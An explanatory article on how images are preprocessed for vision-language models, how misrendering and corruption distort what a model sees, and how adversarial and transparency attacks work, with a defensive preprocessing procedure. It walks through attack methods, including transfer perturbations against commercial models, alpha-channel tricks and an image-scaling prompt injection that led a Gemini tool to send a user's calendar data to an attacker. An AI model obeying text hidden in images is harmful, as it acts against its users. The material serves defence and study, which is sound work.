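# Misrendered and adversarially altered images in multimodal AI: how to detect them and how far to trust what a model sees

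## How an image reaches the model, and where it can change

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to read invoices and charts, describe photographs, and run software agents that navigate web pages from screenshots. Software outside the model first converts the image file into a grid of pixels. A neural network then turns the pixels into a list of vectors, which the language part of the model uses to answer. The image can change at any of these steps, or someone can alter it beforehand. The answer will usually read as fluently as it would have with the correct image.

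### From the file to the answer

Someone might send a model a phone photograph of a medicine label, 2,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high, and ask how many tablets to take a day. Everything that turns this file into the pixels the model works on is called preprocessing.

The image file is first decoded into a grid of pixels. A JPEG file, for example, holds a compressed description of the picture, from which a decoder rebuilds the grid. Each pixel has three channel values, which are numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Even at this step, the model may get less than a person does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepts animated files but uses only the first frame, according to its guide *Vision*.

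Phones commonly save the grid as the sensor captured it and add an orientation tag with the rotation a viewer should apply. If a program along the way drops the tag without applying it, the label ends up on its side. Anthropic's servers correct orientation, according to *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, but they can do so only if the tag is still there. The model can't read the tag itself, because Anthropic's models receive no metadata. Neither do OpenAI's GPT models, according to *Images and vision*. Both companies warn that their models may misread rotated pictures.

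Colour and transparency cause problems less often, but they can make content disappear completely. The colours that channel values represent depend on a colour profile, so a program that ignores the profile shifts the hues. A PNG file may also store each pixel's opacity in a fourth channel. Vision encoders generally take only three channels, so the software has to place a transparent image over a background, and black text becomes invisible if that background is also black.

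The software then resizes the picture in a way that depends on the model's design. Schild and de Melo (2026) describe three designs in *Can't Find Waldo*. Early models such as LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, resample every picture to one small square. Tiling models cut the picture into pieces and add a thumbnail of the whole. InternVL3.5, for example, chooses the number of 448-pixel tiles from the picture's size and proportions, and its encoder processes each tile separately (*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Native-resolution models keep the picture's dimensions and let the amount of data vary. Alibaba's Qwen series adopted this design in its second generation, after resizing every picture to 448 × 448 pixels in its first (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026).

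Even "native" resolution has a limit. Anthropic's standard tier limits images to 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 visual tokens, so the medicine label shrinks to 1,269 × 952, and the software then adds 19 empty columns on the right to reach a multiple of 28. Small print lost in the shrinking cannot be recovered. A single setting can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 image sent to GPT-5.6, which the system rejects at "original" detail but accepts at "high" detail after shrinking it to 2,500 patches.

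The resized pixels go to the vision encoder, a neural network that divides them into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side. For each patch it computes a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the patch and the patches around it. A smaller network, the projection, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors, and most models also reduce their number at this stage. The projection in Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 reduces the number further by averaging a grid of 64 × 64 patches down to 16 × 16, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each resulting vector covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels. The language model takes the projected vectors as input. They are called visual tokens, and each is tied to a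 patch of the image.

How much of the medicine label reaches this stage depends on the model. The table applies each model's published rule to the 2,000 × 1,500 photograph. The counts for LLaVA-1.5 come from *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026), and the formula for Qwen3-VL comes from *VTCBench* (2025).

| Model | Pixels the encoder receives | Visual tokens |
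|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 256 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 576 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high detail | 1,408 × 1,056 | 1,452 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,269 × 952, plus padding | 1,564 |
| InternVL3.5, at most six tiles | six tiles of 448 × 448 and a thumbnail | 1,792 |
| Qwen3-VL | close to 2,000 × 1,500 | about 2,900 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,000 × 1,500, plus padding | 3,888 |

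The language model is the last stage. Most designs insert the visual tokens into the sequence of text tokens and process the two together, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes for Qwen3.5. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the visual tokens out of the text sequence and retrieves information from them in 12 of its 48 language layers. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of its encoder to its first three language layers. In all of these designs, the language model receives information about the image only through the encoder.

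### Three kinds of altered image

A misrendered image is one that decoding, display or preprocessing has turned into a different picture from the one intended. The medicine label that lost its orientation tag is an everyday example. The fault is easy to miss because the original file is sound, and a person who opens it sees the label upright because their viewer applies the tag. Only someone who looks at the pixels that went to the model will find the fault.

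A corrupted image is one that blur, noise or compression has degraded without anyone intending it. For example, the digits on a receipt can smear after it has been forwarded repeatedly through a messaging app. A person who opens the file usually notices the damage, at least if it affects the part that matters, but someone who glances at a thumbnail can miss mild corruption. Anthropic warns that repeated compression hurts its models' performance and advises developers to inspect the actual images they send.

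An attacker makes an adversarially perturbed image by using optimisation to find a small pixel change that leads a model to give a wrong answer, or a specific answer the attacker wants. A marketplace seller might alter a product photo this way so that a shopping agent mistakes a cheap watch for an expensive one. A person looking at the photo would still see the cheap watch and most likely notice nothing odd. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports a test on a small open model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, in which the altered picture looked the same as the original to the eye, but the model's description changed from a military tank to an ambulance. Comparing the file's pixel values with those of a trusted original would reveal the change, but a recipient seldom has the original.

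### Why tiny changes work

Researchers knew that small changes to an image could fool a neural network before vision-language models existed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to a class they chose. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every picture they tried, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In their best-known figure, the image classifier AlexNet labels a column of assorted pictures as ostriches. The average distortion was less than two of the 255 brightness levels.

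The direction of the change to an image, rather than randomness, explains the model's errors. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable left about half of the answers correct, while a far weaker optimised change left none correct.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the explanation of adversarial examples that most people still start from. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the products. To raise the total, an attacker who can change each value by at most ε adds ε to the values with positive weights and subtracts ε from those with negative weights. The total rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average absolute weight. For the same ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of values in the image.

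In an invented example, a weighted sum takes in the 150,528 channel values of a 224 × 224 colour image, and every weight has size 0.01. Changing each value by ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, in the direction given by the sign of its weight moves the total by about 5.9. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.015, some 390 times less. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient of the network's error, which measures how the error responds to each input value, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the error.

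### The perturbation budget

That limit ε is called the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) describe the attacker's task as finding the change δ that maximizes the model's error while the size of δ stays at or below ε. Researchers mostly measure that size by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value.

At a budget of 16/255, an attacker can change a channel value of 120 to anything from 104 to 136. A value of 250 can fall to 234 but rise only to 255, the top of the scale. The budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can change all nine million values in the photograph of the medicine label at once, choosing the direction of each change.

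Published attacks use a wide range of budgets. Fu and Zhang note that 1/255, a single level, is enough to make the predictions of CLIP collapse. CLIP is an OpenAI encoder that matches pictures with captions, and LLaVA-1.5 is built on it. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) uses access to a vision-language model's weights and a budget of 4/255 or less to change what the model reports seeing. The attack that turned the tank into an ambulance used a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. Attacks on closed commercial models commonly use 16/255, as *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) does against versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The success rate of such attacks varies greatly between models.

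A perturbation budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible. A change of 16 levels can go unnoticed in gravel or foliage but show up as faint mottling on a plain white label. Real attackers also don't have to stay within the budget. AdvDiffVLM, one of the rival methods in that comparison, works without the 16/255 limit.

### What the attacker knows

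*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, treats attackers' knowledge as a separate category. Three positions matter in practice for images.

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output and follow the gradient. Anyone who runs a model with openly published weights should assume such an attacker. The attacks with very small perturbation budgets rely on this access. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* did not test whether its perturbations work on other models or survive re-encoding of the file, so its result applies mainly to open models that take the attacker's pixels directly.

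An attacker who can only query the model sends it variants of a picture and works out from the answers which changes help. This takes many attempts, which the operator can log.

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the perturbation without contacting the target model. The attacker computes it on openly available models, called surrogates, and then uses it on the target, whose internals are unknown. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) defines the condition strictly, as no access to the target's architecture, parameters, gradients, outputs or labels. The usual method, described in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), starts with two images, the one to disguise and the one it should pass for. An optimiser adjusts the first, within the allowed perturbation size, until several surrogate encoders represent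 it much as they represent the second. The tests on Claude, GPT and Gemini used five surrogates and 300 rounds of adjustment.

A perturbation that fools one model can also fool another. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that this happened between networks with different layers, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Depending on the pair of networks, between 2 and 87 percent of the examples made to fool one caused errors in the other. Today's open models often have related encoders, and those in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL all belong to the SigLIP family or descend from it. This probably helps the attacker, but the 2013 result suggests that transfer does not depend on it.

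### Why the model cannot simply look harder

The language part of the model has only the visual tokens, so it cannot look at the image again as a person can. If a prompt asks for a second look, or the operator allows more time for reasoning, the model goes over the same tokens again. That can help when the tokens contain the answer and the first reading was careless, but it cannot restore a line of print that resizing removed. When an interpretation seems wrong, Anthropic advises checking that the image is clear and correctly oriented before rewording the prompt.

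Adversarial changes are worse because they are designed to alter the tokens. A transfer attack succeeds to the extent that the encoder's output for the altered picture resembles its output for a genuine picture of something else, such as an ambulance. If the resemblance is close, the language part of the model receives nearly the same tokens as it would from a real photograph of an ambulance, so "an ambulance" is the right answer given those tokens. Misrendering is a milder version of the same problem, in which the encoder correctly represents the wrong picture.

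Altering the tokens of one object may also change how a model describes the whole scene. Vilas and colleagues showed two models a single object on a grey background and asked which of eight kinds of scene it came from. LLaVA-1.5 chose correctly 58.6 percent of the time, or 85.5 percent when any scene where the object could plausibly occur counted as correct. One object's tokens therefore carry a good deal of information about the scene around it. The experiment involved no attacks, so it did not test the effect of altering those tokens directly.

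Software can give the model a second look at part of an image by cropping that region from the file and encoding it again at a larger size. This can recover detail lost in the first resizing. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) studies such crops. But the crop comes from the same file, so if the file's pixels are wrong, the crop is wrong too. Whether a perturbation computed for the full frame survives cropping depends on the attack.

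### What the system has to decide

The system around the model therefore has to decide what to do with a doubtful image, and it has four options. It can accept the image and let the model answer. It can check first, by inspecting the pixels the model received, processing the original file again by another route, asking for a second photograph, or comparing the model's reading with an independent record. It can decline to answer from the image and say why, for instance that the line with the dose is unreadable. Or it can refuse to act, so that the user still gets a description of the label but no order goes to the pharmacy.

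Which of these is right depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on image reliability, the probability that the pixels the model receives faithfully show what the source shows. At a reliability of 99 percent, one picture in a hundred misrepresents its source. Hardly anyone would mind this in captions for a photo album, but a system that orders medicine from photographs of labels could place a wrong order every day.

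## Making sure the model receives the intended picture

The easiest way to make image input more reliable is to fix the software that prepares the image. Its faults occur without an attacker, and most recur on every file of the same kind, so a developer who finds one can fix it permanently. To check for them, a developer can save the pixels at the end of preprocessing, just before they go to the model, and open that image beside the original. A sideways label or a missing line of text will be obvious. Some faults are too small to see and can be found only by comparing pixel values.

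### Decoding

Two programs can turn the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels. A JPEG file describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, which the decoder has to add up. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) compared three widely used libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, and traced part of the difference to fast versions of this step that trade accuracy for speed. JPEG files also store brightness separately from colour, and *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) found that libraries differ in how they convert the two back to red, green and blue. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree to the last bit, so these differences do not mean that any of the libraries is broken.

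Differences between decoders matter when a model is trained on one decoder's output and then receives another's. *SysNoise* (2023) measured such mismatches on more than 20 models and found accuracy losses of up to 9.97 percent in image classification and 10.67 percent in object detection. The study also covered resizing methods and number formats, so these worst cases don't show the effect of changing the decoder alone. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy than smaller ones in the same family. The study did not cover vision-language models.

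Some evidence suggests that vision-language models react to similarly small differences. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that saving test pictures at different JPEG quality settings could shift the ranking of models on a test of depth perception. All the settings were 70 or above, where people hardly notice any change. The paper recommends lossless formats. A system can avoid the problem by decoding each file once and passing the result on as a PNG, which keeps every pixel value.

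Swapped colour channels do more damage. OpenCV puts the blue value first and most other libraries put red first, so code that mixes up the two orders turns a red warning stripe blue. *Challenges and Pitfalls* calls these mistakes "silent errors", because the program runs normally and only some of the predictions are wrong. A plain red test image exposes the swap, because its pixels should be 255, 0, 0 at the end of preprocessing.

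### Orientation

A lost or ignored orientation tag is easy to spot in the final pixels, but developers seldom check them. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) checked the official image-loading code of five models that reconstruct a 3D scene from a set of photographs. Four of the five ignore the tag, so a correctly tagged portrait photo reaches them on its side. In one archive of a public photo collection, 40 of the 155 photos that display as portrait depend on the tag to do so.

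The drop in accuracy varied greatly between models. When Shi and Gong turned three photos in a set of twelve sideways, the most sensitive model's score for locating the cameras fell by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the most robust model's fell by 0.03. The models' confidence scores were a poor indicator of rotation. In the two models with the largest losses, a rotated photo had a lower confidence score than an upright one from the same set in only 70 and 62 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. These are reconstruction models, which don't answer questions, so the sizes of the losses do not carry over to vision-language models. But the loading code is ordinary code for reading image files, so vision-language systems could easily have the same oversight.

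Researchers make the same mistake in their own experiments. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that an audit of its files found 28 images that had been processed in the wrong orientation and had to be processed again. The code loaded images in 13 separate places, and the fix was to make all of them use one shared loader that applies the orientation tag.

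Applying the tag only helps if the tag is right. Editing programs may delete it, or leave it unchanged after someone has rotated the picture by hand, as *Why my photos look sideways or upside down?* (2017) describes. A program that then obeys the outdated tag turns an upright picture on its side. Cameras are inconsistent too. In the tests in *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024), 22 cameras set the tag and the others saved rotated images without one. Shi and Gong found 34 sideways photos in a standard benchmark whose original camera files were all tagged as upright.

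When the tag is missing, software can guess the orientation from the content, but it sometimes guesses wrong. One classifier that Shi and Gong tested turned 98 percent of the sideways photos upright but also turned 3 percent of the upright photos. If 100 of every 10,000 photos arrived sideways, the classifier would correct 98 of them and wrongly turn 297 of the 9,900 upright ones, raising the number of badly oriented photos from 100 to 299. With these error rates, it reduces that number only when more than about 3 percent of the photos arrive sideways. A different tool, which estimates the direction of gravity in the scene, turned none of 407 upright photos. It corrected 97 percent of the sideways photos but only 15 percent of the upside-down ones.

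Asking a vision-language model whether a picture is upright is not very dependable. *RotBench* (2025) asked models to identify which of four rotations each picture had, and the frontier models of mid-2025 struggled. For a medicine label, it is more sensible to ask the user to confirm a preview.

Turning a photo also changes its shape from wide to tall, and later code may crop or stretch it to fit. One of the reconstruction models scored 0.80 with sideways photos and 0.66 after Shi and Gong turned them upright, because its loader stretches every photo to the shape of the first. They recommend padding the photos with blank space instead.

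### Colour profiles

The usual colour profile is the ICC profile, a small block of data inside the file that relates its channel values to a standard description of colour. *Image-Processing Techniques for the Creation of Presentation-Quality Astronomical Images* explains that Adobe RGB, common in print work, covers a wider range of colours than sRGB, the usual standard on screens. The same three channel values therefore represent a stronger colour in Adobe RGB than in sRGB.

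A red stored as 180, 60, 60 in an Adobe RGB file becomes about 208, 57, 57 in sRGB under the standard conversion formulas. If a program ignores the file's colour profile, it keeps the original values, and the model receives a duller red than the photographer saw. The red channel is then off by 28 levels, more than the 16 to which attackers commonly limit their changes. Because the error isn't designed to mislead the model, it will rarely change which object the model reports. But it could change the answer to a question about colour, such as whether a test strip has turned red.

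Files meant for printing can cause worse errors, because they may hold four ink values per pixel instead of three light values, and a program that treats ink as light produces badly wrong colours. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) notes that JPEG XL files may carry any ICC profile, including profiles for printing inks, and that separate colour-management software has to do the conversion. No one seems to have published measurements of how ignored profiles affect vision-language models, but the fix is easy enough to justify without them. It is to convert every image to sRGB with a colour-management library and then remove the profile, so that no later program converts the image again.

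### Transparency

A transparent image has no fixed appearance. If alpha is a pixel's opacity, from 0 to 1, the colour on the screen is

shown colour = alpha × stored colour + (1 − alpha) × background colour.

A half-transparent black pixel looks mid-grey (128) on a white web page. In the Windows 10 Photos app, which has a dark grey background (64), the same pixel has a value of 32. If the software that prepares images for a model drops the alpha channel, the model receives the stored colour, 0. Black text in logos and diagrams can vanish this way by accident.

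An attacker can also exploit the gap by storing one picture in the colour channels and using the opacity to make people see another. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) introduced the idea. Noever and McKee (2024), in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems*, then gave GPT-4 Vision a chart on which a person sees a share price rising, and the model described the falling price stored underneath. Google's Gemini captioned a satellite photograph of a motorway as a nuclear explosion. The trick depends on how the file is displayed, and a person who opened it against a dark background would see the hidden layer show through.

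*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) is the largest survey of the problem. Of the 100 image-recognition systems it covers, 80 open and 20 commercial, 98 dropped the alpha channel and two blended the image with a solid background. ChatGPT read a speed limit of 75 on a sign where people saw 20. Xia and Chen report that every one of their attack images worked on the 98 systems that discard the channel, because the model receives a clear, ordinary picture and describes it correctly. The method only works in grey areas, since a single opacity value applies to all three colours and can't change the balance between them, but X-rays and scanned documents are grey almost everywhere. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) later extended the method to video.

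Current services may behave differently, because these tests used systems from 2023 and 2024, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem. A developer can check a service by sending a harmless transparent PNG and asking the model what it shows.

Ordinary software can flatten an image, that is, blend it with a chosen background, before any model receives it, so Noever and McKee seem too pessimistic in concluding that a cure would take retraining and new model designs. Flattening has to come with a preview, though, because Xia and Chen also made images that deceive systems that blend with a fixed background when the person's viewer uses a different one. A preview defeats this trick by showing the user the same pixels the model receives.

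Xia and Chen offer a detector for cases where the user can't check a preview. It blends the image with each of 256 shades of grey and compares the range of brightness in each result with that of the stored colours. An overlap below 5 percent marks the file as suspicious. The detector correctly classified 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attack images. Xia and Chen argue that an attacker who raised the overlap to evade the detector would make the hidden picture visible. This is plausible, but the attack images in that test came from their own method.

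### Resizing and lost detail

Services that shrink large images don't tell the user that detail has been lost. Claude's standard tier reduces the 2,000-pixel medicine label to 1,269 pixels, which shrinks digits 12 pixels high to less than 8. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured which sizes of detail survive processing by several online services. Part of an image could be lost before it reached the model, and the models differed in how often they then gave a confident wrong answer. Models have also described images that never arrived, so a fluent reply doesn't prove that the model received the image. The remedy for small print is to crop the relevant region from the original file and send it at full size.

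Enlarging a picture by smooth interpolation adds no information and does not reliably help. When Schild and de Melo tried it, several models did somewhat better at 1.5 times the original size before getting worse, while others got worse as soon as the images were enlarged. Padding can also lower accuracy. Models lost at most 10 percent of their accuracy with white space on all sides, but 5 to 18 percent with padding in one direction only, which produces a long, thin picture. They also did worse with images in the top left corner of the white canvas than with images in the middle. If a picture needs padding, it is better to centre it and keep the proportions moderate.

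Even when a detail is still visible after the image is shrunk, a model can miss it because of where it falls relative to the encoder's patches. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, asked models to count the cells in a coloured grid. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever the edges of the cells lined up with the edges of the patches, because each patch then contained a single flat colour and no edge. This alignment is rare in photographs but might occur in tables, pixel art and computer-drawn charts. A slight change of scale moves the lines back inside the patches.

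### How shrinking can reveal a different picture

Software shrinks a picture by computing each new pixel from the old pixels around it, and methods differ in how many old pixels they use. If a picture shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 16. The nearest-neighbour method copies one of those 16 pixels and discards the rest, while area averaging uses all of them.

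| Method | Old pixels used when shrinking fourfold | When shrinking eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 of 16 | 1 of 64 |
| Bilinear, without extra smoothing | 4 of 16 | 4 of 64 |
| Bicubic, without extra smoothing | 16 of 16, unequally weighted | 16 of 64, unequally weighted |
| Area averaging | 16 of 16, equally weighted | 64 of 64, equally weighted |

If one pixel in a white block is black and nearest neighbour copies it, the new pixel is black. Area averaging would give 239, a slightly darker white. With nearest neighbour, the few copied pixels decide what the small picture shows, and a person looking at the full picture may not notice them. The small picture can mislead by accident, as when fine regular patterns such as woven cloth or newspaper print turn into broad false stripes, or because someone altered the image on purpose.

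Xiao and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2019. In 2020 Quiring and colleagues analysed the weakness and proposed a defence designed for it. Most targets in those years were image classifiers that resized every input to the same small size. According to Xia and Chen, the attack was awkward in practice because the attacker had to find out how far and by which method the target shrank its images, cropping or filtering could spoil the effect, and the hidden picture might show at full size if the reduction was too small.

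Vision-language models made the weakness more serious, because a hidden picture can now contain words that the model may follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where a model treats text in a document or image as an instruction from its user. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

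In the main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool an image that looked harmless. When the tool shrank the image, an instruction became legible, but the user never saw it because the tool shows no preview. The model then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that links applications. The attack also depended on the Zapier connection's default configuration, which approved every such action without asking. A confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop it. Vertex AI Studio did show a preview, but it was of the full-size original, which is arguably worse than no preview.

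Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system must transform an image, it should show the user the result, even in command-line tools. The firm advises against looking for the safest resizing method, since different methods have different weaknesses. It regards confirmation before sensitive actions as the strongest defence. Neither its account nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a reply from Google or Genspark.

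Two later studies tried to measure how far the threat reaches. *Chameleon* (2025) describes an automated attack that adjusts its image according to the target model's replies, and claims success in 84.5 percent of cases, against 32.1 percent for fixed images. An operator who watches for long series of similar uploads has some chance of noticing it. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, fixed their 300 images before contacting any target. They counted an attack as successful only if the model failed to report the hidden words at 512 × 512 pixels and did report them after shrinking. Across four commercial models the success rate depended strongly on the final size:

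| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Even LLaVA-1.5, which is among the models that shrink images the most, works at 336 × 336, so this attack mainly threatens systems that pass thumbnails to a model. The attack also had less effect on what models did than on what they reported seeing. When Gemini 3 Flash encountered the images on a web page while acting as an agent, it reported hidden text in 68 percent of trials, up from 37 percent in the baseline, but took a harmful action in only 4 percent, up from 2.3 percent. GPT-4o's results followed the same pattern.

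In the same study, averaging over the whole area barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 68 percent with no defence to 67 percent. Median filtering, blurring and JPEG compression did no better. This is probably because these images carry the words in broad patches of light and dark, which averaging preserves. The older attacks rely on scattered single pixels, which averaging blends into the pixels around them. Area averaging is therefore still worth using, but it can't replace checking the final pixels.

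Comparing the image across sizes did help. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the large one. The detector cut the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent. After the attackers had one round to adapt to it, it still cut their success rate from 42.5 to 15 percent. It rejected none of 70 clean images, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of around 4 percent. It needs ten readings for every image, which is a lot for a busy service.

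No resizing method removes the ambiguity completely, because many large pictures shrink to the same small one. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) reports constructing pairs of different images that become identical, pixel for pixel, under the resizing that deployed models use. Each pair works for only one resizing method. The technique was harder to apply to ordinary photographs, and its simplest version worked on none of 200. Because nobody can reconstruct the original image from the pixels the model received, an operator investigating an incident needs both the original and those pixels.

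### One pixel more or less

Resizing an image can change a model's answer even when nothing in the image is hidden or lost. In models that split images into tiles, one extra pixel can change the whole arrangement of tiles. In other models, the grid of visual tokens changes just as abruptly. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a one-pixel difference in height took MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four tiles to two. The model had correctly read the number 24 below the name Lopez, but after the change it answered 1.

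A single example could be chance, since any small change may flip an answer. Lin and colleagues therefore made two pairs of images, close in size, from each picture. The images in each pair differed by one pixel in height or width, but that pixel switched the arrangement in only one of the pairs. The researchers asked the same question about every image and counted how often the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across seven models and four sets of questions, switching the arrangement raised the rate of these changes by 5.59 percentage points. The effect was smallest for questions about ordinary photographs (3.84 points) and largest for documents (7.32 points). The two InternVL models had samples of only 22 to 95 images per task, and one of them showed the largest effect. The average for the other five models is about 4.9 points, so the finding doesn't depend on the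 small samples.

A further test separated the effect of the tiling from that of the pixels. Switching the arrangement on a fixed image caused more flips than changing the image under a fixed arrangement, by 3.6 to 7.9 points depending on the model. Forcing the same arrangement on both images of a pair reduced disagreement in all four models tested. The finer arrangement also made three of them slightly more accurate but used 24 to 44 percent more visual tokens. Neither arrangement improved accuracy for Qwen3-VL.

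Lin and colleagues then collected 300 errors that a different arrangement would have avoided, and asked the models to transcribe the relevant part of the image instead of answering the question. In 178 cases (59.3 percent), the model could transcribe the full answer from the same visual tokens it had been given when it answered wrongly, so it had received the information but not used it. In one model, LLaVA-NeXT, the researchers blocked the language part's access to the image region containing the answer. After correction for the disruption that blocking itself causes, this changed 82 percent of answers under the good arrangement but only 38 percent under the bad one. The model was therefore relying less on the right part of the picture under the bad arrangement.

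This suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the model copy out the relevant field before it answers. For the medicine label, the user would first ask for a transcription of the line with the dose, then ask how many tablets to take. The study's headline recovery rate of 97.2 percent does not show how well this works without help. The rate covers only the 178 readable cases, and the recovered cases make up 58 percent of all 300 errors. It also counts a case as recovered if any one of many prompts succeeded. Some prompts used human annotations of where the answer was, and the last group used the correct field values to select the best of the model's transcriptions. Asking the model to check its answer recovered 18.5 percent. Lin and colleagues describe reliable automatic recovery as unsolved.

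### A procedure

Most of these faults come from several programs handling the image differently. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software built on language models, recommends preparing images in a single dedicated routine with documented size limits, so that others can reproduce and audit what the model received.

1. Decode the file once, with a fixed version of one library, and keep the original file unchanged.
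2. Apply the orientation tag and then delete it, so that no later program turns the picture a second time. If there is no tag, let the user confirm which way is up.
3. Convert the colours to sRGB and check that red comes first.
4. Flatten any transparency onto a fixed background, normally white. White text on a transparent background will disappear, so the routine should warn the user if flattening leaves an almost uniform picture.
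5. Reject images that are too large, or ask for a crop of the part that matters. If shrinking is unavoidable, average over the whole area, keep the proportions, and use one standard size that lies within the service's published limits and away from the points where the tiling switches.
6. Save the result as a PNG and build the preview from that file, never from the original.
7. Log the file that went to the model together with the original, the library versions and the detail setting. Since the pictures may contain medical or financial data, the log needs the same protection and deletion dates as any other such record.

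A preview only helps if it is large enough to read and someone looks at it. In an automated system, where nobody looks, reading the image a second time at a different size can replace part of this check.

The routine ends where the provider's own processing begins. A customer can't inspect that processing directly, but can test it by sending a test card. The card might have a short word close to each edge, an arrow pointing up, a patch of known colour and a line of very small print. Hu and colleagues suggest using marks near the borders to find out whether a service crops its images. If the model can no longer read a word that it read last month, the provider has probably changed the model or the steps before it. The test takes one request, so an operator can run it every day and after every software update.

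## How far corruption and adversarial changes alter answers

Ordinary corruption usually lowers a vision-language model's accuracy by a few percentage points, though some distortions reduce it far more. An attacker can do much more damage with a smaller change to the pixels. In tests from September 2026, one transfer attack got ten commercial models to describe roughly the scene the attacker wanted about 75% of the time.

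### Ordinary corruption

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models on pictures distorted in 49 ways, from fog and grain to watermarks and compression. It applied 42 distortions at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on what the picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which asks professional-level questions in subjects from science to the humanities.

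Removing the image lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models get much of their score from the text of the question. MMBench is therefore a better measure of how damaged images affect answers, and the figures below are from MMBench unless otherwise stated.

Most distortions lowered accuracy only slightly. The published scores imply an average loss of 1.7 to 3.5 points over all 133 settings, depending on the model, from a starting accuracy of 85 to 91 percent. The table shows the points lost by two of the families at the mildest, middle and strongest settings.

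| Distortion | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsample") | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Solarizing (inverting the bright pixels) | 5.5 / 5.0 / 9.0 | 6.9 / 6.7 / 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
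| Shot noise (low-light grain) | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
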